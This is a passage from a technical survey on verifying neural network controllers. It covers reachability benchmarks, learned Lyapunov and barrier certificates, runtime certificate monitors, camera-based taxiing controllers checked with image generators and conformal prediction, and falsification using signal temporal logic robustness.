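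They tested FABRIC on three problems from ARCH-COMP, a competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems, which has a category for neural network controllers. The problems were a moving cart with four state variables, a simplified car with four, and an aircraft's orientation with six. For the largest controllers, the computing times in seconds were:

| Problem | Steps | Forward only, both properties | FABRIC, reaching the goal | FABRIC, avoiding danger |
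|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 20 | 3 | 17 | 9 |
| Car | 50 | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
| Orientation | 10 | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

A forward run checks both properties at once, so its time should be compared with the sum of FABRIC's two times. By that measure, FABRIC is 3.7 times faster for the large car controller, takes about twice as long for the orientation problem, and is much slower for the cart, where the forward method left little room for improvement. For the avoidance proof alone, FABRIC is also faster on the orientation problem. The researchers chose the split between forward and backward steps by hand, and a better split might change these results.

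The forward method took two hours on a desktop processor to analyse ten steps of the orientation problem. The HorizontalCAS analysis covered 195 steps, but only position and heading could vary freely. Adding state variables is still what makes these proofs computationally demanding, and a realistic drone model needs more than six to describe position, speed, orientation and rotation.

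## Learned Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

A certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state. If the number moves in the right direction during one step from any state, it also does so during every later step, so checking a single step from every state can prove a property for all future time. This also avoids the errors that build up in a reachability analysis. However, finding the function is often difficult in practice, according to Akinwande and colleagues. No single method works for every system, so researchers now often train a neural network to serve as the certificate.

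### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function $V$ proves that a system settles at a goal state $x^*$, such as a drone hovering at a fixed point. If $g(x)$ is the state one step after $x$, the conditions are

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \text{ for } x \ne x^*, \qquad V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x),$$

for some constant $\kappa$ between 0 and 1.

The system $x' = 0.5x$ has its goal at 0, and $V(x) = x^2$ meets all three conditions. Since $V(x') = (0.5x)^2 = 0.25\,V(x)$ for every $x$, the value falls to a quarter at each step. Starting from $x = 8$, for example, the values are 64, 16, 4, 1 and so on. From any starting state $x_0$, the value after $t$ steps is $V(x_0)/4^t$, which tends to zero. Since $V$ is zero only at the goal, $x$ must approach the goal.

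Most systems need a $V$ that combines several variables. For a pendulum with friction, the angle alone is not enough, because the pendulum keeps swinging away from its lowest point. The pendulum's total energy never increases, so it is much closer to what is needed.

The conditions often hold only near the goal. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system reaches the goal, and a certificate usually covers part of it. Suppose engineers have checked that $V$ falls everywhere in a box $\mathcal{B}$ where a cart is within 1 m of its goal and moves at no more than 1 m/s. A cart at 0.9 m that is moving outward at 1 m/s may leave the box before the controller can stop it, and nobody has checked what $V$ does outside. In their 2026 tutorial on α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues therefore certify only the states in the box with $V(x) < \rho$, where $\rho$ is a chosen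 level. The verifier has to prove that every $x$ in the box satisfies

$$V(x) \ge \rho \quad\text{or}\quad \bigl(V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x) \;\text{ and }\; g(x) \in \mathcal{B}\bigr).$$

The system then moves from any state below the level to another state in the box and below the level, so the same argument applies at the next step.

### Barrier certificates

In collision avoidance the aircraft doesn't have to settle anywhere, only to avoid NMACs. A barrier certificate $B$ proves this by separating the starting states from the unsafe ones. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give conditions for continuous time, which in a simple form are:

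- $B(x) \ge 0$ for every starting state
- $B(x) < 0$ for every unsafe state
- $\dot{B}(x) \ge -a\,B(x)$ wherever $B(x) \ge 0$, with $\dot{B}$ for the rate of change of $B$ and $a$ for a positive constant.

The third condition means that $B$ can't be falling on the boundary, where $B = 0$, so no trajectory crosses to the unsafe side. Further inside, $B$ may fall, but its maximum rate of decrease shrinks as it approaches zero. $B$ therefore stays at or above $B(x_0)e^{-at}$, which is never negative.

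A barrier can exist even if the system never settles. An example is the discrete-time system $x' = 0.5x + w$ with a disturbance $|w| \le 0.5$, starting states $|x| \le 1$ and unsafe states $|x| \ge 2$. In discrete time, the third condition becomes that $B(x') \ge 0$ whenever $B(x) \ge 0$. The function $B(x) = 2.25 - x^2$ is nonnegative exactly when $|x| \le 1.5$, and from any such state the next state satisfies $|x'| \le 1.25$. The system therefore stays safe forever, although the disturbance may keep pushing it away from 0.

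### Training and checking in turn

Researchers usually find neural certificates through counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, the loop of learner and oracle that Seshia and colleagues proposed for correct-by-construction design. The learner trains the certificate, and often the controller with it, on a sample of states. The oracle is a verifier, and any state it finds that violates one of the certificate's conditions joins the sample for the next round.

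For a Lyapunov function with its goal at 0, a typical training loss is, in simplified form,

$$L = V(0)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[\max\bigl(0, -V(x_i)\bigr) + \max\bigl(0, \dot{V}(x_i)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where the $x_i$ are the sampled states. Each term is positive when one of the conditions fails.

Suppose, for example, that a vehicle's next state is $x' = x + x^3 + u$, the controller is $u = -kx$ with one trainable number $k$, and $V$ is fixed at $x^2$. The region to certify is $-1 \le x \le 1, but the first sample contains only $x = 0.5$ and $x = -0.5$. With $k = 0.5$, $V$ falls from 0.25 to 0.14 at both points, so training stops. The verifier then finds $x = 1$, where the next state is 1.5 and $V$ rises from 1 to 2.25. Once this state is added to the sample, $k$ has to be above 1, and training might arrive at 1.2. Then $x' = x(x^2 - 0.2)$, so $|x'|$ is at most $0.8|x|$ throughout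 the region, and $V$ falls by at least 36% at each step. The verifier can prove this, so the loop ends.

The loop may never get this far with real networks. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) ran it without any earlier training on a cart that balances a pole and on a drone that flies in a vertical plane. Every run failed because new counterexamples accumulated faster than training could remove them. They solved this by adding an earlier stage that trains $V$ to be 0 at the goal and to approach 1 at the edge of the true region of attraction. The current $V$ shows roughly where the edge is, so the program can pick training states from both sides of it. Random sampling rarely picks states from both sides, because the cart's final region fills less than 1% of the training domain. With both stages, every cart run ended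 in a proof.

Another remedy is certified training, which Li and colleagues describe in the tutorial. The program divides the domain into boxes, computes a guaranteed bound on the violation in each one, and trains the networks to lower these bounds. It splits any box where this doesn't work. For the planar drone, the resulting model was five times faster to verify than one trained only on counterexamples.

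### What the last round proves

If the loop ends because a sound verifier has shown that no violating state exists, the result is a proof that every trajectory of the model starting in the certified region settles at the goal or, with a barrier, stays safe for all time. For Lyapunov functions, researchers usually exclude a small neighbourhood of the goal, because $V$ and its rate of change are both nearly zero there and tiny errors can look like violations. With suitable checks at the neighbourhood's edge, the proof then shows that the system enters the neighbourhood and stays there.

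Often, however, the loop ends because a search has stopped finding violations. Some programs search by following gradients, which *PolarNet* (2026) describes as an approximate method that makes training more efficient. The first training stage of *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) stops once fewer than 1% of the sampled states violate the condition and the store of counterexamples has stopped growing. This is a sensible point to pause training, but it is not a proof, because trajectories may escape through the states that still violate the condition.

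If the loop doesn't end, the controller may still be safe, because a state where $V$ rises rules out only $V$, and a different function might work. A well-known two-variable system always settles at its goal but has no polynomial Lyapunov function. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) found a piecewise linear Lyapunov function for it, valid in a box around the goal, in about 8 seconds. To show that a controller is unsafe, engineers need an actual trajectory into an unsafe state, like those that Bak and Tran produced.

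A proof is also invalid if it omits one of the required conditions. Li and colleagues found that in two earlier methods, the trained controller did not output the command that would hold the system at its goal. The goal was therefore not an equilibrium, and the claimed convergence guarantee was unsound.

### Certified regions and computing times

In the 2025 experiments, Li and colleagues had to accept weaker evidence as the number of state variables grew:

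| System | State variables | Volume of the region | Verifier's time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, stronger motor | 2 | 2,947 | 3.6 seconds | proof that it settles |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 306 | 21 hours | proof that it settles |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 6.6 million | 58 hours | proof that it can't leave a certain region; search found no violations |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | 1.2 billion | – | over a million simulated flights settled |

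The volumes are in the units of each system's own variables, so they can't be compared between rows. For the planar drone, the verifier checked only a thin shell around a region and showed that $V$ falls everywhere in the shell. The drone therefore can't get out through the shell, but there is no proof that it settles at the goal. For the three-dimensional drone, a longer search found violations even after extended training, so its region is not certified.

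Small certified regions used to be a serious weakness. For the cart, two earlier methods certified regions with volumes of 0.02 and 0.93, while this method certified one of 306. Each method trained its own controller, so better controllers may explain some of the gain, but much of it probably comes from letting the training domain grow. The program simulates trajectories from the current region and enlarges the domain to include the states that successful trajectories visit.

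The long computing times arise partly because the verifier has to bound $V$ and the vehicle's motion together. Hyperlyve, the tool by Yarbrough and colleagues, separates them. A certificate made of ReLU units is linear within each of many flat-sided pieces of the state space, and Hyperlyve lists these pieces and checks them in parallel. To show that $V$ is positive, it checks only the corners of each piece, because a linear function is smallest at a corner. To show that $V$ falls, it has to handle only the motion as nonlinear, because the slope of $V$ is constant within a piece. It also returns a counterexample from every faulty piece (221 in one early round), whereas other verifiers stop after one.

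Yarbrough and colleagues tested it on a robot arm with two joints, four state variables and a neural controller. Hyperlyve checked the final certificate in 143 seconds, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck timed out after an hour. The whole loop took 53 minutes. The domain was small, with each joint within 22.5 degrees of its target, and the region with a guarantee is smaller still. None of Hyperlyve's three tests checks whether the arm can leave the domain, so, as with the cart in the box, convergence is guaranteed only for the largest set $V(x) < \rho$ that fits inside it.

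Running time depends on more than the number of variables. Hyperlyve needed just 77 seconds for a ten-variable epidemic model with no neural controller. But Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking a certificate of this kind is co-NP-complete, so no tool is likely to be fast on all of them. Hyperlyve also can't train controllers yet. It listed 39,835 linear pieces of an ACAS Xu network in 8 seconds, but its proofs assume that the closed loop moves smoothly, whereas ACAS Xu jumps between five advisories.

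### When the model is uncertain

A real vehicle never follows the equations of motion in these proofs exactly. If engineers can put a limit on the difference, they can treat it as a disturbance. Take $x' = 0.5x + w$ again, now with $|w| \le 0.1$. Then

$$V(x') = (0.5x + w)^2 \le 0.5\,V(x) + 2w^2 \le 0.5\,V(x) + 0.02.$$

If $V(x)$ is at most 0.04, then $V(x')$ is too, so once $x$ is within 0.2 of the goal it stays there. From further out, the excess of $V(x)$ over 0.04 at least halves at every step. The α,β-CROWN tutorial has a general version of this condition. However, the verifier must cover every combination of state and disturbance, so each disturbance adds a dimension to a problem whose difficulty already grows quickly with dimension.

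When accurate equations are unavailable, researchers can derive a model from recorded data. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) does this from a single trajectory, provided that the trajectory is varied enough to reveal the system's dynamics. A solver then checks a neural barrier certificate against that model. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), a solver confirmed the Lyapunov conditions for a magnetically levitated iron ball with three state variables. Both results depend on how well the recorded data represent the system, and the first method has the same scaling problems as its predecessors.

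Sensors also introduce error. According to *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024), earlier guarantees mostly assumed that the controller receives the exact state. The paper's method also covers controllers that receive only sensor readings, but the state estimate then becomes part of the closed loop and adds variables.

### Checking a certificate during operation

Henzinger and colleagues avoid most of the growth in the number of points to check as the dimension rises by checking the certificate only where the vehicle is about to go. With 100 grid points along each axis, a check of a six-dimensional space needs $10^{12}$ points, but a check along one path needs only about 100. Since nobody knows the exact path in advance, their monitor computes a cone that contains every state the vehicle could reach within a short time, using the limits on the commands but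 not the controller itself. If the cone contains no unsafe state, the monitor does nothing more. Otherwise it finds the part of the boundary $B = 0$ that lies in the cone and checks the barrier conditions there, one linear piece at a time. If a check fails, the monitor triggers a fail-safe.

They tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a command every 100 milliseconds. For a certificate with eight layers of 16 units, a check of the whole state space had not finished after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average and found faults in the certificate. It raised a warning in 5 of 323 approaches with a lookahead of 4 seconds, and in 164 with a lookahead of 20 seconds.

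A warning means that the certificate fails somewhere in the cone, not that the satellite is heading for danger. A fail-safe that interrupts half of all approaches would be hard to use in practice, but a shorter look-ahead leaves less time to react. Warnings are guaranteed to be timely only if each check finishes within one control interval, which an average check time of 16 milliseconds doesn't establish. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that checks near the boundary can take longer because they involve many pieces. The monitor also needs a model to compute the cone. If the vehicle is already close to the boundary, even a correct warning may come too late for the fail-safe to work.

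## Controllers that act on camera images

Most of the proofs described so far assume that the controller receives the state itself, perhaps with a small error. A controller that works from a camera receives an image instead, so the proof needs a description of which images can occur. The function $h$ in the control loop equation $o_t = h(x_t, v_t)$ provides that description. For a radar, $h$ might be the true distance plus an error of at most 5%. For a camera, $h$ would have to turn the aircraft's position, the height of the sun, the weather and every skid mark into the brightness of each pixel, and nobody has such an equation. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is not even an established method for modelling the range of images a system might meet.

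The number of inputs is a second obstacle. A taxiing controller that receives position and heading has two inputs, and dividing each into 128 intervals gives 16,384 cells, which a verifier can work through. A greyscale image of only 8 by 16 pixels has 128 inputs, and the same division would give about $5 \times 10^{269}$ cells, nearly all of them noise. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* that engineers would have to define every arrangement of pixels that looks like a runway.

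Many verification studies avoid this by starting from one photograph and allowing each pixel to change by at most $\delta$. The resulting set can include implausible images and exclude ordinary ones. Suppose a painted centreline has brightness 0.8 and the tarmac 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\delta = 0.15$, the set includes an image in which both are 0.65 and the line has vanished, but it excludes an ordinary shadow that darkens part of the scene by 0.2. A shadow changes many pixels together and can be described with a few numbers. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) make this criticism in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* and build a geometric mapping from states to images that a verifier can bound. That approach suits scenes whose appearance follows from geometry, but Katz and colleagues doubt that an exact mapping exists for complicated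 real scenes.

### TaxiNet and its task

TaxiNet is a neural network that Boeing developed for an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes a 24-layer network that takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between its direction and the centreline. A conventional controller turns these estimates into steering commands. On 11,108 test images, the estimates were wrong by 1.2 m and 7.9 degrees on average. The system is required to keep the aircraft within 8 m of the centreline, beyond which it would leave the taxiway, and its heading within 35 degrees of the centreline.

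Katz and colleagues use a much smaller network for the same task, with the 8 by 16 images mentioned above. The images come from a flight simulator and show a runway from the right wing of a Cessna taxiing at 5 m/s. With $p$ for the cross-track error, $\theta$ for the heading error and $\phi$ for the steering angle, the closed loop is

$$p' = p + v\,\Delta t \sin\theta, \qquad \theta' = \theta + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t \tan\phi, \qquad \phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta,$$

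where $v$ is the speed, $L$ the 5 m between the front and back wheels, and $\hat p$ and $\hat\theta$ the network's estimates, with angles in degrees in the steering rule. An aircraft 5 m to one side and parallel to the centreline should steer 3.7 degrees towards it. If the network puts it only 3 m away, it steers 2.2 degrees, which is still the right direction, so a proof can succeed even with imprecise estimates.

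### Verifying the controller with an image generator

Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), which consists of two networks that train against each other. A generator produces images for a given state, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from the training images. The generator also receives two random numbers, called latent variables, which account for differences between images taken in the same position, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. They trained the cGAN on 10,000 images from a 200 m stretch of runway.

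Most verifiers can't handle the original generator's architecture, so the researchers first trained a simpler generator, with four layers of 256 ReLU units, to imitate it. The generator's output has the same format as the controller's input, so they joined the two into a single network whose four inputs are $p$, $\theta$ and the two latent variables. For each of the 16,384 cells, a verifier then found the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause. The rest of the proof is an ordinary reachability analysis.

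The analysis showed that the aircraft stays on the runway, whose edges are 10 m from the centreline, if it starts anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error. From starting positions across the whole width, with heading errors of up to 10 degrees, the reachable set shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region near the centre and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for an aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards. Such an aircraft would probably leave the runway.

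This guarantee covers every sequence of images the generator can produce, even if the latent variables jump between moments. It doesn't cover images the generator leaves out, and an incomplete generator makes the proof easier. One of the two simplified generators produced only views between the dashes of the centreline, so a proof based on it could have succeeded without testing the controller on any dashes. The researchers noticed this in the images and confirmed it by measuring the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could make. They used the better generator, but restricted its latent variables to between −0.8 and 0.8 because it produced artefacts near the limits of −1 and 1. This removed 36% of the latent space from the proof, although little was lost by their distance measure.

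The measure compares generated images with the training set, so it can't detect gaps in that set. Here those gaps include other runways, weather conditions and times of day, and any differences between the simulator and a real camera.

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) reduced the overestimate in these proofs by analysing several steps together, as FABRIC does for controllers without a camera. With cells twice as high and wide, their two-step version could prove safety at 3 seconds, but the original method and their single-step version could not.

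### Replacing the network with its error rates

Păsăreanu and colleagues remove both the images and the network from the proof. They sort cross-track errors into five bins and headings into three, then count how often TaxiNet puts a test image in each bin. The result for headings is a small table of probabilities:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
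| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

This table, a similar one for position, the controller's rules and a simple model of the aircraft together make the closed loop a Markov chain, which moves between a finite number of states with known probabilities. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance of ever reaching a forbidden state. Its running time doesn't depend on the size of the network, and a calculation over 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second.

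The first two steps can be calculated by hand. An aircraft on the centreline and heading straight should keep going straight, but according to the tables it does so with a probability of only 0.61. It turns right with probability 0.27, mainly because TaxiNet so often misclassifies "straight" as "left", and turns left with probability 0.12. After a right turn, the probability of mistakenly turning right again is 0.037, and in this model two right turns take the aircraft past 35 degrees. The chance of violating the heading requirement within two decisions is therefore about $0.27 \times 0.037$, or 1%. Much of that risk arises because the model allows only three headings, so the result is more useful for comparing designs than as a forecast.

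One such comparison tested a run-time guard, a set of rules for detecting patterns of activity inside the network that tend to accompany large errors. When an image fails the check, the system takes another. The guard accepted 82% of the images, and 76% of the headings for these were in the correct bin, up from 70%. The probability of violating either requirement also fell.

The accuracy of the calculated probabilities depends on the test images, which Păsăreanu and colleagues assume are independent samples from the same fixed distribution that the aircraft will encounter. They also computed confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of images, but managed only four steps before running out of time. The intervals leave out errors that never occurred in the data. For example, in 629 images from an aircraft on the far right, TaxiNet never placed the aircraft left of the centreline,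 but the true rate of that error could still be nearly 0.5% at 95% confidence. In the one case small enough to check, including such errors made very little difference.

The independence assumption is a more serious problem. The Markov chain draws a new perception error at every step, but consecutive images show the same stretch of taxiway in the same light, so a real error may last for many steps. The same problem affects the guard. If its rejections were independent, ten in a row would have a probability of about 3 in 100 million, but mud on the lens would make it reject all ten images.

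Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, show how much can depend on the light. They divided the test images into bright and dark ones and found that TaxiNet put 91% of headings in the correct bin in the first group and 54% in the second. They then calculated the worst-case probability of straying too far from the centreline within 40 steps, for an aircraft that starts centred and straight at least 90% of the time:

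| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Drawn again at every step from the mixed data | 0.307 |

The last row shows the estimate the original method would give, which is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. Separate tables correct this, but only if the relevant conditions have been identified and images collected for each. Watson and colleagues also derive a bound for conditions that occur in an unknown order. If every 20-step period has a failure probability of at most $\epsilon$, whatever its lighting, then the probability of failure over $k$ periods is at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^k$. This bound holds only if the aircraft begins each period in a state for which $\epsilon$ is valid, which the proof must also establish.

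### World models with physical settings

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, return to generated images but use a latent variable with a physical meaning. The images come from a world model, a network that learns to generate the observations an environment would produce. In their main example, the latent variable is the altitude of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees, and the proof covers all the images the model produces over that range. In a GAN, a latent variable between −0.8 and 0.8 corresponds to no particular condition, so it is unclear what weather a proof over that range covers.

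The model builds an image from the state alone and then adjusts it to the conditions. If $m$ is an intermediate set of image features and $z$ the physical setting, the adjustment is

$$m' = (1 + \gamma(z))\,m + \beta(z),$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned linear functions. It rescales and shifts whole layers of the image, so the state controls the geometry and the sun mostly controls the appearance. Existing verifiers can bound every operation involved. The colour model has only 28,591 parameters and takes about half a minute to train.

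On the taxiing task, the researchers compared only image quality, because earlier work had already verified that system. A world model with 50,000 parameters had an average pixel error of 0.037 on images it had not been trained on. The 232,000-parameter generator from 2021 had an error of 0.041, although it had been trained on those images. A larger world model reduced the error to 0.032.

They ran their verification procedure on a car that must brake before it reaches a stationary obstacle. The state is the distance, up to 60 m, and the speed, up to 30 m/s, divided into 10,000 cells:

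| Image model | Procedure | GPU-hours | Proved safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | earlier, by Cai and colleagues | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale GAN | new | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour world model | new | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The complete result in the second row uses the old GAN, so it is due to the new procedure, which combines forward and backward analysis with a search for failures. The world model made the colour version tractable, since the corresponding GAN's verification problem didn't fit into the processor's memory. All but three of the colour version's undecided cells had yet to be analysed. The large number of unsafe cells is mostly due to the car's limited braking. Full braking decelerates the car at 7.9 m/s², so from 30 m/s it needs about 57 m to stop, and in roughly 32% of the starting states no controller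 could prevent a collision.

To get the colour result, Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the benchmark's distance-estimating network with a simpler one. The original network uses attention, which is hard to bound, and they have not verified the benchmark with it. For comparison, they trained an attention network of the same size. In 10 GPU-hours they could verify only 10 cells with it, against 120 with the simpler network. But the attention network's average distance error was 0.17 m, compared with 0.38 m for the simpler network.

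The proof holds for the model's images at any sun altitude, even if the altitude changes abruptly between frames. It does not cover rain, fog or a dirty lens. The training images come from a driving simulator, and the researchers acknowledge that there is no formal guarantee that the model matches the camera it replaces.

A model can also make proofs look better by omitting variation in the images. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a model that produces one image per state, and reports reachable sets 2 to 637 times smaller than with a GAN. Part of the gain is genuine, because the model's images and the resulting trajectories were closer to the real closed loop on all four benchmarks. The rest probably arises because, with one image per state, the proof doesn't have to cover changes in lighting.

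### From generated images to real ones

A proof about generated images proves nothing about real ones. It covers a specific set of images, and a photograph with one extra shadow is outside that set, however similar it looks. Measures of image quality don't solve this problem, because a network may respond very differently to two nearly identical images. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, also regard the validity of image-generating models as an open question. Generated images are better suited to finding faults, since engineers can check each suspected failure with the real camera.

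Geng and colleagues' answer is to bound the error in the network's estimates on recorded images and leave the images themselves out of the proof. They write the estimate as the true value plus an error $e_t$ and find a limit on $e_t$ by conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes no assumption about the shape of the error's distribution. Engineers record $N$ runs with known true states and note the largest error in each. They sort these $N$ numbers and take the one at position

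$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where $\lceil\;\rceil$ means rounding up. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the largest error in the next run will not exceed it. The reason is that the new run is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $N+1$ runs. With 99 runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, the limit is the 95th smallest value. A reachability analysis then treats $e_t$ as a disturbance within that limit, and its reachable sets contain the whole trajectory with probability at least 95%.

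If engineers use only the largest error from each run, they need just 19 runs to get a finite limit. If they instead set a separate limit for each of 320 time steps and added up the risks, each step could have only a 320th of the 5% total risk, and they would need at least 6,399 runs. The drawback of using the largest error is that a few large errors determine the limit everywhere. TaxiNet puts the aircraft's position in the correct bin 84% of the time near the centreline but only 25% to 36% of the time at the far edges, so a single limit would be much too pessimistic near the centreline.

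*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the state space into regions with separate limits. In the later study, Geng and colleagues also let the permitted risk differ between regions, as long as the total is $\alpha$. Their program searches for the division that should keep the reachable sets small, giving extra weight to regions the vehicle visits often and to early steps, whose errors have longest to grow. On a simulated car that has to climb a hill and a one-tenth-scale racing car, the sets were significantly smaller than with limits that vary over time. However, more regions require more data, and using five regions, each with a 1% risk, requires at least 99 runs.

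The same idea could extend a proof about generated images to real ones. Engineers would put a statistical limit on how far the network's estimates for real images differ from those for generated ones, and widen the range of possible commands accordingly. The 2025 study of deterministic world models leaves a similar limit, on the difference between the two closed loops' trajectories, to future work.

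Conformal prediction doesn't require the image model to be complete, but it assumes that the next run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that their order doesn't affect their joint probability. Daytime runs don't meet this condition for a night-time taxi, and changing the controller can also violate it, because the vehicle then visits different states. A robust version of the method, which *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) recommends for moving from simulation to reality, allows for a limited change, but someone has to specify how large that change can be. Small risks also require many runs. For $\alpha$ equal to one in a million, the formula gives no finite limit with fewer than 999,999 runs.

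Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, test whether an existing safety guarantee still holds in a new environment. They start with a table of error rates like the one for TaxiNet, but give each probability a range, and calculate the highest failure probability $\beta$ that the ranges allow. They then collect runs in the new environment and estimate the probability $1-\gamma$ that its error rates lie within those ranges. They can then conclude, with confidence $1-\gamma$, that the system is safe with probability at least $1-\beta$. Wider ranges raise the confidence but weaken the safety claim. In tests on an artificial navigation task and the hill-climbing car, the method reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones. It still requires recorded runs with known true states from every new environment,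 so it provides no guarantee for conditions the vehicle first meets in service.

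## Falsification: searching for a violation of a written requirement

Falsification uses a program that simulates the closed loop many times, measures how close each run came to violating the requirement, and uses the results to choose the next run. The controller can be of any size or design, because the program only has to run it. For a camera-based controller, the simulator only has to produce the next image, whereas a proof needs a description of every image the camera might produce. The requirement must first be converted into a numerical measure, because a yes-or-no result can't guide the search before it finds a violation.

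### How a requirement becomes a number

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a limit, for example "the horizontal separation is more than 500 ft". "And", "or" and "not" combine such statements, while "always" and "eventually" apply them to a period of time. An engineer can require the separation to exceed 2,000 ft within 30 seconds of every alert.

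The number is called robustness. Fainekos and Pappas defined it for a closely related logic in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, developed several versions that measure how far a trajectory is from satisfying or violating a requirement. In the most common version, the robustness of a basic statement is its margin, such as the separation minus 500 ft. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the smallest value over the period, and "eventually" takes the largest. A negative result means the trajectory violates the requirement.

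To avoid an NMAC, two aircraft must always keep more than 500 ft of horizontal separation $h$ or more than 100 ft of vertical separation $v$. The robustness of this requirement is

$$\rho = \min_t\, \max(h_t - 500,\; v_t - 100).$$

For an encounter with three recorded moments, in feet:

| $h$ | $v$ | Horizontal margin | Vertical margin | Larger margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 50 | 200 | −50 | 200 |
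| 450 | 120 | −50 | 20 | 20 |
| 480 | 90 | −20 | −10 | −10 |

The smallest number in the last column is −10, so the encounter violates the requirement. At the third moment, the aircraft needed 10 ft more altitude difference to reach the safety limit.

### When the scale misleads the search

This calculation treats a vertical foot as equal to a horizontal one, but dividing each margin by its limit is just as reasonable. The third moment would then score −0.04 because of its horizontal margin. Rescaling never changes the sign, so the verdict on a finished run stays the same, but it can change which of two safe runs looks closer to failure.

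Suppose that at the worst moment of one encounter, the aircraft are 2,000 ft apart horizontally and at the same altitude. In another, they are 1,000 ft apart vertically with no horizontal separation. Their robustness values are 1,500 ft and 900 ft, so the search would concentrate on encounters like the second. But if aircraft approach each other at 300 ft/s horizontally and only 25 ft/s vertically, the first encounter is 5 seconds from a violation and the second is 36 seconds away. Dividing each robustness value by the corresponding separation limit (500 ft horizontally, 100 ft vertically) gives 3 and 9, which ranks the first encounter as closer to a violation.

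The problem is worse when the quantities have different units. One standard test requires a car's speed to stay below 50 for the first 8 seconds if its engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds. The robustness is either the peak engine speed minus 3,000 or 50 minus the peak car speed, whichever is larger. If the engine peaks at 3,800 rpm, the first value is 800 and the second can't be more than 50, so the car's speed has no effect on the score. The score therefore guides the search only towards lower engine speeds, which tends to slow the car down, although a violation requires the car to go faster.

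Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call this the scale problem. They use a bandit algorithm, which divides a limited number of attempts among several options according to the results each has produced. Here the options are the parts of the requirement, and the result is how much progress the search has made on each.

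### Search methods

Let $\theta$ stand for everything the search can vary. For a one-minute aircraft encounter, $\theta$ could contain the starting positions and 12 turn rates for the intruder, one for each five-second interval. Falsification tries to minimise $\rho(\theta)$ and stops as soon as it finds a negative value.

Random sampling draws each $\theta$ independently of earlier results, so it serves as a baseline. Simulated annealing makes a small change to the current $\theta$ and keeps it if the robustness falls. If the robustness rises by $\Delta$, the algorithm still keeps the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, which helps it escape local minima. It lowers $T$ as the search goes on. A change that raises the robustness by 10 ft has a 37% chance of acceptance when $T$ is 10 ft, but only 0.7% when $T$ is 2 ft.

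Bayesian optimisation suits slow simulators. It fits a statistical model to the runs so far and uses it to predict the robustness of untried inputs, with an uncertainty for each prediction. It then simulates an input whose predicted robustness is low or very uncertain.

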